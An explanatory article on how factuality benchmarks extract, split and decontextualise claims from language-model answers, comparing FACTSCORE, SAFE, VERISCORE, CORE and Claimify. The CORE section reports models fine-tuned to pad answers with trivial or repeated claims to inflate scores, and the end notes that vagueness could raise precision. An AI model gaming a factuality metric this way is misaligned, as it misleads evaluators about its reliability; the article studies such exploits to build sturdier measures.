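# Deciding which statements can be checked: manual and automatic claim extraction and decontextualisation in factuality benchmarks

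## How a factuality benchmark turns a text into claims

A factuality benchmark tests how much of a text is true, or at least how much of it agrees with a chosen body of evidence. The text being tested, called the source text, is usually an answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. When the answer is several sentences long, researchers usually break it into claims, which are short declarative statements that a checker can judge one at a time. They then look up evidence for each claim, give it a verdict such as "supported" or "not supported", and report the share of claims that the evidence supports. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, call systems that work this way "decompose-then-verify".

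Claim extraction is the step that lists a text's claims before they are checked. The person, model or prompt that performs it is the extractor. The extractor determines which statements are checkable, meaning fit to include in the check, and how to word each one so that it makes sense without the surrounding sentences.

Consider an invented example. A user asks a language model about the Hoover Dam and gets this answer:

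> It was finished in 1936. It is a marvel of engineering. Officials said last year that it supplies power to more than a million people. Visitors should book ahead.

The first sentence states a fact, but a checker who sees it alone can't tell what "It" refers to. "A marvel of engineering" is an opinion. The third sentence reports what unnamed officials said, and the year meant by "last year" depends on when the model wrote the answer. One could check both whether officials said this and whether the dam supplies that many people. The last sentence is advice.

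### Why researchers split an answer

Long answers mix true and false material, often within a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, had people check ChatGPT biographies against Wikipedia. An average sentence held 4.4 separate pieces of information, and 40% of sentences combined supported pieces with unsupported ones. A single true-or-false label cannot record this mix. In one of the paper's examples, the evidence supports two thirds of the facts in one biography and a tenth of the facts in another, yet an all-or-nothing rule gives both a zero. Min and colleagues argue that adding a middle label such as "partly supported" does not help much, because its definition may be subjective and annotators may disagree about it.

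It is less clear whether splitting also makes the verdicts more accurate. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had a model judge the original rumours. Splitting helped when each smaller claim came with the passages that annotators had picked out for it. When the same block of evidence was repeated after every smaller claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. The model was judging single complicated statements rather than scoring long answers, but a benchmark that searches the web for each fragment of an answer also has to match the right evidence to each fragment.

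### From source text to verdicts

Checking a text's factuality involves six tasks: selecting statements, splitting them, rewriting them, retrieving evidence, giving verdicts and computing a score. The first three make up claim extraction.

Selection removes the parts of a text that should not be checked. An extractor designed to keep only facts would keep the first and third sentences about the dam and drop the opinion and the advice. Sometimes it has to remove part of a sentence. Microsoft's *Claimify*, a blog post about the extraction system that Metropolitansky and Larson built, gives the example "The partnership between John and Jane illustrates the importance of collaboration", in which only the existence of the partnership can be checked.

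Splitting, or decomposition, turns a sentence into atomic claims, each meant to carry a single piece of information. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the sample given to its claim-listing model, in which two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is a politician and that he is an attorney. Splitting has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into a claim for each state, and that splitting could continue down to "California exists".

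Decontextualisation rewrites each claim so that it keeps its original meaning when it stands alone. "It was finished in 1936" becomes "The Hoover Dam was finished in 1936". "Last year" becomes a calendar year, if the extractor has the date of the answer. The officials are harder to identify, because the answer never names them, and a guess would add information. A claim is underspecified if it still lacks a detail needed to settle whether it is true.

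Rewriting can also change a claim's meaning. In an example from the Microsoft post, the source sentence said the U.N. had found that contaminated water made residents of Derna, Libya, ill. A simple prompt reduced this to the claim that the water made them ill, turning one organisation's finding into a general assertion. The claim about the dam changes in the same way if "Officials said" is dropped. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore also ask for entailment, meaning that the claim must be true if the source text is true, and coverage, meaning that the list captures all the verifiable content of the text.

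In practice, systems reorder or combine these jobs. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) splits first, then rewrites, and selects last. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) does all three with one prompt, which shows the model a sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after. Some newer evaluators also change how claims are verified. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore extracts and verifies all claims in roughly a single pass of one model, while FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search for claims on which the model is already confident.

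After the claims are extracted, the benchmark retrieves evidence for each one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a retrieval module that takes each claim cᵢ and returns a set of evidence snippets Eᵢ, and a verifier that uses both to output a label yᵢ. Song and colleagues use the claim itself as the search query and read up to ten Google results, so a claim that says "It" instead of "the Hoover Dam" is unlikely to retrieve the right evidence. Other researchers restrict the sources. Min and colleagues use Wikipedia, and Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, accept only pages from 1,397 approved web domains. Automatic search can also miss evidence. Wang and colleagues collected five pieces of evidence per claim, but annotators still had to search by hand for 222 of 661 claims.

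A verdict is often less informative than it sounds. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and was inconclusive for the remaining 42%. They then merged the last two groups into one category, "unsupported", so few of the claims in it had been shown to be false. Some claims were undecided because their wording was vague. One, for example, mentioned "a systematic review" published in 2019 without identifying it. The score is the same whether the answer or the extractor left out the detail.

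OpenAI's pipeline partly guards against faults of this kind. The checking model receives the user's prompt and the full answer along with the claims, and it is instructed not to count an error when the evidence contradicts the claim but not the answer. This safeguard is impossible in a benchmark that passes on only the claims.

### From verdicts to a score

The basic score is factual precision, the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports. In the notation of Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, if an extractor produces T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

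P = S / T

Min and colleagues compute this fraction for each answer, weighting every claim equally, and average it over the prompts that the model did not decline to answer.

The extractor determines T. Suppose that evidence supports the date of the dam and the figure for its power supply. If the extractor lists only those two claims, the answer's precision is 2/2, or 100%. If it also lists the opinion and the advice, for which a checker finds no support, the precision is 2/4, or 50%. Published scores also depend on which claims are counted. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt. ChatGPT's results were 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant, with abstentions making up the rest. Its published score of 58.3% equals 50.0 divided by the sum of those three percentages. Without the irrelevant facts in the denominator,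 the score would be about 65%.

Another weakness of precision is that a model can raise it by saying less. Song and colleagues therefore combine it with a measure of recall, R = min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims in an answer and K is the number needed for full marks. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R). With K set at 20, an answer with 24 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.89. An answer with two claims, both supported, has a precision of 1 but an F1@K of 0.18. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from the models' answers in each domain, so K also depends on the extractor.

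A model's improvement can look quite different when errors are counted per claim rather than per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits the claim-level rate and reports whether an answer contains any error and whether the model repeats the error the user had flagged. Neither measure divides by the number of claims, though both still require a decision about what counts as an error.

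### Where people work and where models work

Benchmarks divide the work between people and models largely because manual annotation is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues found that annotating a 120-word answer by hand, from splitting to correction, took about an hour and a half, and a 400-word answer more than four hours. With a tool that offered automatic drafts and evidence, annotating a document of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, and calculated that human annotation of the 6,500 further biographies they scored automatically would have cost $26,000.

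In both projects, people corrected a list of claims that a model had drafted. Min and colleagues' annotators accepted or revised atomic facts generated by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and a different group then judged the facts. Wang and colleagues had pairs of annotators edit the automatic claims separately and then resolve their disagreements. Annotators who start from a draft will probably keep much of it, so the resulting lists are not an independent human standard.

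Elsewhere, a model extracts the claims alone and people check a sample afterwards. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the paper's authors read 410 claims from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer, and 13 (3.2%) were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. OpenAI uses models for the whole process. When it asked people to assess claims that one of its grader models had extracted from answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, they agreed with the grader's verdict on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. The comparison covered only claims the grader had extracted, so it could not reveal statements the grader had missed.

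### Measuring agreement between annotators

Wherever people select claims or give verdicts, a benchmark is only as dependable as their agreement with one another. The raw percentage of matching labels can mislead, because two people who both say "checkable" nearly every time will match often by luck. Chance-corrected agreement removes that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

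A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators sort 100 statements, and each calls 90 of them checkable. They agree on 90 statements, 85 that both accept and 5 that both reject. By chance alone, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. This gives κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is modest despite the 90% agreement. If each had accepted only half of the statements, the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80.

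This formula is Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators. Fleiss's kappa works for larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. Metropolitansky and Larson used alpha when three annotators marked sentences as containing or not containing a factual claim. Alpha rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements.

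Agreement scores are hard to compare when they come from different formulas. Akhter and colleagues report agreement of 0.81 on verdicts for their smaller claims, but they use Bennett's S, which treats every label as equally likely by chance. Bennett's S would give the two annotators a score above 0.80, where kappa gives 0.44. Min and colleagues do not correct for chance, and report 88% to 96% agreement on verdicts, depending on which model wrote the biographies.

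### Two kinds of benchmark

Some benchmarks score a model's answers. They run the extractor on every new answer, so the way it extracts claims affects the model's score. Others test automatic checkers, which give verdicts on claims. These benchmarks supply a fixed set of claims with human verdicts and score a checker on how well it reproduces those verdicts. The claims are extracted once, when the researchers build the dataset, so every checker is tested on the same claims, including any faulty ones.

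Niwa and colleagues built a benchmark of the second kind in Japanese. A fairly small model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, extracted 1,913 claims from 170 answers. Its instructions ended with a check that each claim was concrete and objectively verifiable. Three annotators then read every claim with the question and the full answer, and labelled 9.1% of them "Unevaluable", for instance because they were opinions. The label generally stood only if all three chose it, so at least one annotator may well have had doubts about a larger share.

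*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead of extracting claims. The benchmark covers long research reports that models compile from the web, and it keeps each sentence word for word, together with the full report. A sentence fails if any part of it fails. This avoids the noise of imperfect splitting, but it keeps the sentences that are partly right and partly wrong, which were the reason Min and colleagues split sentences. *DeepFact* also shows that human verdicts can be unreliable and can improve with review. Specialists working alone in their own fields were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims with known answers, and reached 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence that models had proposed.

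| Benchmark | Purpose | Who extracts claims | Who gives verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, human evaluation | Score answers | Model drafts, people revise | People |
| Song and colleagues | Score answers | Model | Model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 tests on public prompts | Score answers | Model | Model |
| Wang and colleagues | Test checkers | Model drafts, people correct | People |
| Niwa and colleagues | Test checkers | Model | People |
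| Huang and colleagues | Test checkers | Nobody: original sentences | People, reviewing models' proposals |

### The two decisions in dispute

The first decision is which statements to include. Min and colleagues' method is meant to list every statement in the source text. Song and colleagues want only verifiable statements, those that evidence could show to be true or false. A third view is that the list should include only check-worthy statements, which are verifiable and also important or uncertain enough to deserve the effort of checking.

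The second decision is how much context to include in each claim. The simplest approach only resolves references, so that "It" becomes "the Hoover Dam". A more demanding approach also adds time, place and participants wherever the source text provides them. Metropolitansky and Larson consider missing context a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. Huang and colleagues leave the sentence unchanged and give the checker the whole document.

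## The view that every statement should be checked

The simplest way to select statements is to keep all of them. The extractor turns everything in the source text into claims, and the checker evaluates each one. Min and colleagues popularized this approach with FACTSCORE, and most later extractors are either extensions of it or attempts to correct it.

### The case for extracting everything

An extractor that leaves statements out can hide errors. If it mistakes a false statement for an opinion and drops it, the answer's factual precision rises, and the list of claims doesn't show that anything was dropped. An exhaustive list is easier to audit, because a reader can compare it with the source text sentence by sentence and treat any gap as a mistake. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses a check of this kind, in which annotators judge whether the atomic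 facts from a sentence together capture its full meaning and reject a set whose omissions distort it.

A complete list of small claims also shows where the errors are. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT correct biographies it had written, using passages from Wikipedia, with and without human verdicts on each atomic fact. With the verdicts, its score for finding the words that needed changing rose from 43.9 to 63.5 out of 100, and it returned the text unchanged or declared it free of errors 3.9% of the time, down from 37.3%. The experiment didn't include verdicts on whole sentences, so it can't show how much of the gain came from splitting sentences into atomic facts.

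Splitting text into small claims also allows partial credit for sentences that mix true and false details. Applying the same rule to every text prevents a model from gaining an advantage because the extractor happened to dismiss more of its statements as opinion, but only if the extractor splits every text equally finely.

### How FACTSCORE produces its claims

Min and colleagues' score assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the evidence supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the evidence neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia, because biographies mostly contain specific, objective statements. They warn that the method does not suit nuanced or debatable material.

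For the human evaluation, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI were asked for biographies of 183 people. A program divided each biography into sentences, and InstructGPT broke each sentence into atomic facts, guided by eight worked examples. Human annotators then revised these facts, splitting them further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so the model split sentences too finely more often than not finely enough.

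A second group of annotators gave each fact one of three labels:

- **Supported**: Wikipedia shows that the fact is correct.
- **Not-supported**: Wikipedia contradicts the fact or does not settle it.
- **Irrelevant**: the fact does not belong in an answer to the prompt, whether or not it is true.

The third label, "irrelevant", covers two situations. In the first, a whole sentence is off topic, as when a biography of John Estes describes the actor William Estes. In the second, a fact depends on an earlier one that turned out to be wrong. For example, one biography listed the television show *Maalaala Mo Kaya* among Ylona Garcia's appearances. Annotators found no support for the appearance, so they marked the fact that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show as irrelevant. Otherwise the model would have earned credit for a true statement about a show that did not belong in the biography.

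Annotators also had instructions for overlapping facts. Suppose a biography credits someone with a Grammy in 2013, when the person won an Academy Award that year. The list might contain both "He won the Grammy Award" and "He won the Grammy Award in 2013". Annotators had to reject the first and accept the second, because the second adds only the year, which is right. This keeps one mistake from counting twice, but it means accepting a claim that is false as worded. In the automatic version of FACTSCORE, a model labels each fact separately as true or false, so it should reject both. The automatic version also uses InstructGPT's drafts without human revision and has no "Irrelevant" label.

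Annotators checked opinions too. The instructions told them to mark a remark about someone's friendly personality as not supported unless Wikipedia had something similar. Subjective statements caused some trouble even in biographies. They were involved in 21% of the cases Min and colleagues examined in which two annotators disagreed about a fact, and they made up five of 30 unsupported facts sampled from PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI often copied these subjective statements from Wikipedia itself.

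### SAFE and LongFact

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) extended the approach beyond biographies. It introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. The prompts are requests for detailed answers about particular objects, such as people or places, or about broad concepts.

Song and colleagues describe SAFE's claim extraction as three steps:

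1. **Extraction.** A model splits each sentence into atomic claims, using FACTSCORE's prompt and worked examples with a short task description added.
2. **Revision.** A model rewrites each claim to replace vague references, such as pronouns, with what they refer to. Metropolitansky and Larson note that it sees the entire answer while doing so.
3. **Relevance check.** A model reads each claim again and decides whether it is relevant enough to check.

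SAFE needs the revision step because it searches Google. FACTSCORE can leave "he" in a claim because its checker is already given the subject's Wikipedia article. But revising and reviewing claims one at a time is slow. In 2024, Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims with sequential GPT-4 calls.

The relevance check is an exception to the rule of extracting everything, and it brings back the discretion that the rule was supposed to remove. Wei and colleagues justify it with an answer about the Eiffel Tower that includes a statement about the Nile. When Song and colleagues applied SAFE to five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims. Of the removed claims, 58% were relevant, and the rest were tautologies or not claims at all. One text answered a question about how castles used to look, and the check discarded the construction dates of a castle given as an example. Five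 texts are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the result supports the argument against letting an extractor leave things out.

### Atomicity has no clear endpoint

Requiring an atomic claim to carry one piece of information doesn't determine how many pieces a sentence contains. Metropolitansky and Larson's sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York splits naturally into one claim for each state. An extractor could then derive the claims that at least one state has banned plastic bags, that California has a ban of some kind, and that "California exists".

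Each of these follows from the original sentence, and each could pass for a single piece of information. The same problem arises with any statement, because every statement entails weaker ones, which are also more likely to be true. Suppose that only California had introduced a ban. The two-way split would give the sentence a precision of 1/2, or 50%. If the extractor added the three further claims, all of which are true, precision would rise to 4/5, or 80%, although the sentence would contain the same error.

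*CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, has an explicit stopping rule: a claim is atomic if it cannot be broken into smaller factual units with distinct truth values. This rule does not clearly stop the California sequence, because "California exists" can be true while "California implemented a plastic bag ban" is false. The extractor could treat California's existence as a presupposition of the claim and not a part of it, but it would then need a rule for telling presuppositions from parts. The method's worked example, about a motorcycle parked by "paint chipped doors", includes the atomic fact "the doors are paint", which is false even if the original description is true.

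Another option is to set by convention where splitting stops. *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical statements, has different rules for two kinds of text. In answers to consumers' health questions, a sentence listing three side effects becomes three claims, but a sentence that identifies a drug as an antihistamine containing a certain compound stays whole. In clinical vignettes (short patient cases), each sentence is one claim by default, even if it describes several properties or a chain of causes. These rules are easy to follow, but they lose two of the advantages claimed for extracting everything, since the rule varies with the text and a partly true sentence in a vignette can't get partial credit.

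Some sentences can't be usefully split because their parts mean little without the connection between them. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their criteria for good claims because splitting has no endpoint and because earlier studies suggest that finer splitting does not consistently improve fact-checking.

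### Overlapping, trivial and subjective claims

Song and colleagues developed VERISCORE, which extracts only verifiable claims, to address problems with FACTSCORE and SAFE. Their examples show how an exhaustive list of claims can distort a score. From a passage about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted four claims, each more specific than the one before: that the house is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is among the best such museums, and that it is among the best of them worldwide.

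The last claim entails the other three, so if evidence supports it, one statement earns four points. If the house were not a museum, one mistake would produce three false claims. This makes it hard to defend the assumption that every fact in such a list matters equally.

The pattern probably comes from the examples in FACTSCORE's prompt, which SAFE reuses. One example turns a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into a series of claims that begins with "Collins became an astronaut" and adds a few words at a time, ending with his selection by NASA in 1963. Another turns a list of four football teams into eight claims by repeating each one with "during his professional career". A model that follows these examples will produce overlapping claims even when it makes no mistake.

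Checking every statement does not require the claims to overlap, however. *DecMetrics* (2025), a set of measures for judging lists of claims, rewards lists that cover the whole source text but penalises claims that repeat one another. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* likewise has annotators look for both missing and redundant facts.

SAFE also extracted claims that were trivial ("3.2 is a number"), vague ("All My Sons has key themes"), subjective ("I am 1000% better") or personal ("My grandpa assembled a TV"). Trivial claims raise precision because they are nearly always true, while subjective and personal claims lower it because no search could confirm them. A model that writes in a chatty style could therefore score worse than one that pads its answers with obvious statements.

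The examples come from a study in which three annotators compared SAFE's claims with VERISCORE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. This result is less damaging to SAFE than it looks, because the annotators were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VERISCORE aims to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the worst claims. Several of the texts were personal stories or fiction, unlike the biographies for which Min and colleagues designed their method. But annotators preferred VERISCORE's lists for biographies too.

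### Filtering the list afterwards with CORE

A defender of exhaustive extraction can reply that the extractor should still list everything, and that a separate step should remove repetitive and trivial claims before scoring. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a filter, which selects a subset of unique and informative claims from any extractor's list.

CORE enforces uniqueness by comparing every pair of claims with a model trained to recognise entailment. If one claim entails the other, CORE can keep only one of them. It uses the same kind of model to check whether each claim follows from its source sentence, and a set share of the selected claims must pass.

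To measure informativeness, Jiang and colleagues write a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies, these include "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X exists". Another model estimates how probable a claim c is, given each of these background statements h. The weight of the claim is

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

A claim that is almost certain once we know that X is a person has a weight near zero. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.01, and a probability of 0.05 gives a weight of 3.0. CORE subtracts a small constant from every weight, so the most obvious claims fall below zero and drop out. It then finds the permitted combination of claims with the highest total weight:

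maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse

Here xᵢ is 1 if CORE keeps claim i and 0 if it doesn't. Under these rules, CORE could keep only one of the four Longwood House claims, normally the last and most specific.

The weights also discourage hedging. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, an exhaustive extractor may list the combined claim and each half. Jiang and colleagues want this answer to score 0% instead of 50%, so CORE keeps the combined claim when it has more weight than its parts together. But a half-right sentence can also lose its partial credit if CORE keeps it whole, even if the model wasn't hedging.

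To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, to write two kinds of bad answer. One version wrote uninformative statements, for example that a footballer exists and has certain abilities. The other repeated easy facts in different words. The researchers compared both versions' scores with those of the original model.

| Scoring method and domain | Normal answers | Uninformative answers | Repetitive answers |
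|---|---|---|---|
| FACTSCORE, biographies | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| FACTSCORE with CORE, biographies | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| SAFE, biographies | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| SAFE with CORE, biographies | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |
| SAFE, medical questions | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| SAFE with CORE, medical questions | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Without the filter, empty biographies score more than 20 points higher than real ones. GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% on FACTSCORE after learning to write uninformative biographies, and CORE reduced this to 0.7%. Jiang and colleagues also falsified about half of the supported claims in normal biographies and then added padding. With enough padding, these texts scored higher than the originals on FACTSCORE, but never with CORE. A recall measure based on the number of supported claims would not solve the problem, because padding increases that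 number too.

The results are good evidence for filtering when developers train models to maximise a factuality score, but weaker evidence that CORE scores ordinary answers correctly. Jiang and colleagues had no human verdicts for comparison, so it is unclear whether the 12-point drop for normal medical answers corrects an inflated score or introduces an error.

CORE does not handle opinions either. "One of the best museums in the world" is improbable given only that the museum exists, so it would receive a high weight although no evidence could settle it. Jiang and colleagues allow users to add a relevance filter, but someone then has to decide what counts as relevant. The background statements also have to be chosen by someone. CORE offers a fixed, published procedure for these decisions, and its results hardly changed when Jiang and colleagues swapped one entailment model for another (correlations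 of 0.98 or higher).

### Who still extracts everything

Exhaustive extraction remains common. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FACTSCORE that keeps FACTSCORE's three assumptions, including equal weights. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) uses SAFE's splitting scripts on both the model's answer and the expected answer, and compares the two lists. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long answers, still assumes that an answer breaks down into units that are each true or false.

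AI companies also use these benchmarks, sometimes with changes. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announcement includes FACTSCORE results on 500 biography questions, reported so that lower is better. For GPT-5, OpenAI took prompts from LongFact and FACTSCORE but wrote its own instructions for extracting claims. These cover all factual claims in an answer, up to about 100, except fiction, repeated claims and claims unrelated to the prompt. An evaluation that names one of these benchmarks may therefore not use its original extractor.

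Other recent work has moved away from listing every claim. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adopts VERISCORE's extraction procedure and gives important facts more weight when it measures recall. *ForeSci* (2026), which tests judgement about future AI research, caps the number of claims per answer and leaves out generic advice, stylistic remarks and duplicates. *TriQua* (2026) keeps only objective content that a fact-checker could in theory verify, including the factual part of a sentence that also contains an opinion.

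## The view that only verifiable statements should be checked

On the second view, an extractor should keep a statement only if evidence could show it to be true or false. Opinions, advice, fiction and hypotheticals then never reach the checker, so they don't affect the score.

### Why unverifiable statements should not count

Song and colleagues object that exhaustive extraction lowers a model's score for sentences that contain no mistake. In one example from their paper, an answer compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape, which no search result will support.

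Counting such remarks lowers precision even though the facts in the answer stay the same, as happened with the opinion and the advice in the dam example. In the extreme case, a story whose events are all invented would score close to zero, although it deceives nobody.

However, excluding whole categories of statement leaves some factual claims unchecked, because opinions and advice often contain them. In *AFaCTA*, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) give the example "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID," which some earlier datasets would discard as an opinion. They argue that a false claim can do harm whether or not "I believe" comes before it. Advice raises the same problem, since an answer that recommends a drug as a cure also conveys that the drug works. An extractor that follows this view therefore has to separate the factual part of a sentence from the rest, which it can't do from the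 type of sentence alone.

### Three working definitions

Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with all the modifiers needed to identify the people, things or events involved. Nvidia's founding in California in 1993 is an event, and Westborough being a town in Massachusetts is a state. This definition mainly determines how much goes into one claim. Taken literally, it doesn't exclude opinions, since "The Hoover Dam is a marvel of engineering" also describes a state.

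VERISCORE excludes statements mainly through a list in its prompt, which rules out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, subjective statements, suggestions, advice and instructions. In one worked example, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and then speculates that the sport's history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The model should extract only the claim that Garnett said "you can't get your youth back." Song and colleagues call their definition a working one and hope that others will improve it.

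Ni and colleagues wrote their definition for sorting sentences from political speeches and tweets, without splitting or rewriting them. A factual claim is a statement that explicitly presents verifiable facts, even if it also expresses an opinion. A fact is verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker to evidence. The annotation guidelines illustrate this with three sentences:

- "Birmingham is small" is not verifiable, because it gives no standard of smallness.
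- "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is more verifiable, but it doesn't specify whether to compare area or population.
- "Birmingham is small in population size, compared to London" is verifiable.

Specificity is a matter of degree, so annotators could answer "maybe" and then decide whether the sentence leaned towards fact or opinion. The word "explicitly" also excludes facts that a sentence only implies. A governor who thanks "my wife of 34 years" has explicitly stated the length of the marriage, but someone who calls a pizza delicious has only implied that pizza is a food.

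*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* has the most detailed rules of the three. Its prompt defines a verifiable claim as a concrete assertion that reliable sources such as Wikipedia or Google Search could settle. Verifiable claims include events, people's roles, quantities, attributed statements and short replies that depend on the question, such as "John" as an answer to "Who is CEO?" The prompt excludes introductions, summaries, general opinions, unattributed speculation, instructions, headings and statements that information is lacking.

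That last exclusion is questionable. The trained model correctly followed the rule when it dropped, from a sentence about Lina Medina, the remark that little else is known about her whereabouts. But an answer that says that nothing is known about a well-documented person is wrong, and this rule would leave the error unchecked. The model also kept the claim from the same sentence that Medina "lived a relatively private life", which is hardly more specific than "Birmingham is small".

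| | Song and colleagues | Ni and colleagues | *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Single event or state, with identifying details | Enough detail to guide a fact-checker | Concrete assertion that reliable sources could settle |
| Fact mixed with opinion | Keep the fact | Accept the sentence if the fact is explicit | Keep the specific fact |
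| Reported speech | Keep quotations verbatim, with their source | Accept as verifiable | Keep as a fact about what someone said |
| Predictions | Exclude hypotheticals | Accept if specific | Exclude speculation unless attributed |
| Advice | Exclude | No separate rule | Exclude |

The first sentence of the Hoover Dam example, which gives the year of completion, meets all three definitions. So does the sentence about the officials, though the definitions differ on what its claim is. Neither "a marvel of engineering" nor the advice to book ahead should meet any of them.

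Small changes in wording can affect whether a statement counts as verifiable. Ni and colleagues accept "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because rankings and surveys provide evidence about it. By the same reasoning, "one of the best dams in the world" might count as verifiable even though "a marvel of engineering" does not.

The definitions also lead to different results. Metropolitansky and Larson applied several methods to the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same version of GPT-4o throughout. Ni and colleagues' method found factual content in 71% of the sentences, while VERISCORE extracted claims from 40%. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own system, extracted claims from 58%.

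### How Claimify handles ambiguity

Claimify divides claim extraction into three steps, each with its own prompt. It takes a question and an answer and works through the answer sentence by sentence.

In Claimify's first step, selection, a model reads the sentence with up to five sentences on either side and decides whether it contains anything verifiable. If only part of the sentence is verifiable, the model rewrites the sentence to keep only that part. "Mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second" becomes "speeds up to 600 rotations per second". A sentence about endangered organisms keeps the threats from logging and mining but loses the speculation that some species may not survive much longer. Claimify runs this step three times, and a sentence goes forward if at least two runs find verifiable content.

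The second step, disambiguation, looks for two kinds of ambiguity:

- **Referential ambiguity** means that it is unclear what a word or phrase refers to. In "They will update the policy next year", this applies to "They", "the policy" and "next year".
- **Structural ambiguity** means that the grammar allows more than one reading. A sentence might say that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. Perhaps both companies made progress in both fields, or perhaps each worked in one.

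The model then judges whether the question and the preceding sentences resolve the ambiguity, meaning that a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. If the answer has mentioned that Company A builds solar panels and Company B helps farms save water, readers would probably assign one field to each company. If it has only called both companies "environmental pioneers", they would have no basis for choosing. The rule depends on how well the model predicts readers' agreement, since no actual readers are consulted.

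If any ambiguity remains, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even the clear parts. Otherwise it passes a clarified version to the third step, decomposition, where a model splits the sentence into claims that can stand alone. Square brackets mark details that the model has inferred from the context. For example, a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East might lead to the claim "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

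Dropping ambiguous sentences prevents Claimify from attributing to a text something it doesn't mean, but it can also leave errors unchecked. Claimify dropped one sentence that cites CNN on solar power. It was unclear which year "10 years from now" referred to, and whether CNN or the writer had predicted that solar power could dominate the US electricity grid. The same sentence stated that solar power emits no greenhouse gas or air pollution, which a checker could have examined separately.

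Similarly, Claimify may drop the sentence about the dam's power supply if it isn't given the answer's date, because "last year" is then ambiguous. Suppose the figure of a million people is wrong. An extractor that keeps the figure gives the answer a precision of 1/2. If Claimify drops the sentence, only the completion date remains and precision is 1/1. A model could therefore raise its precision by making its less reliable statements vague.

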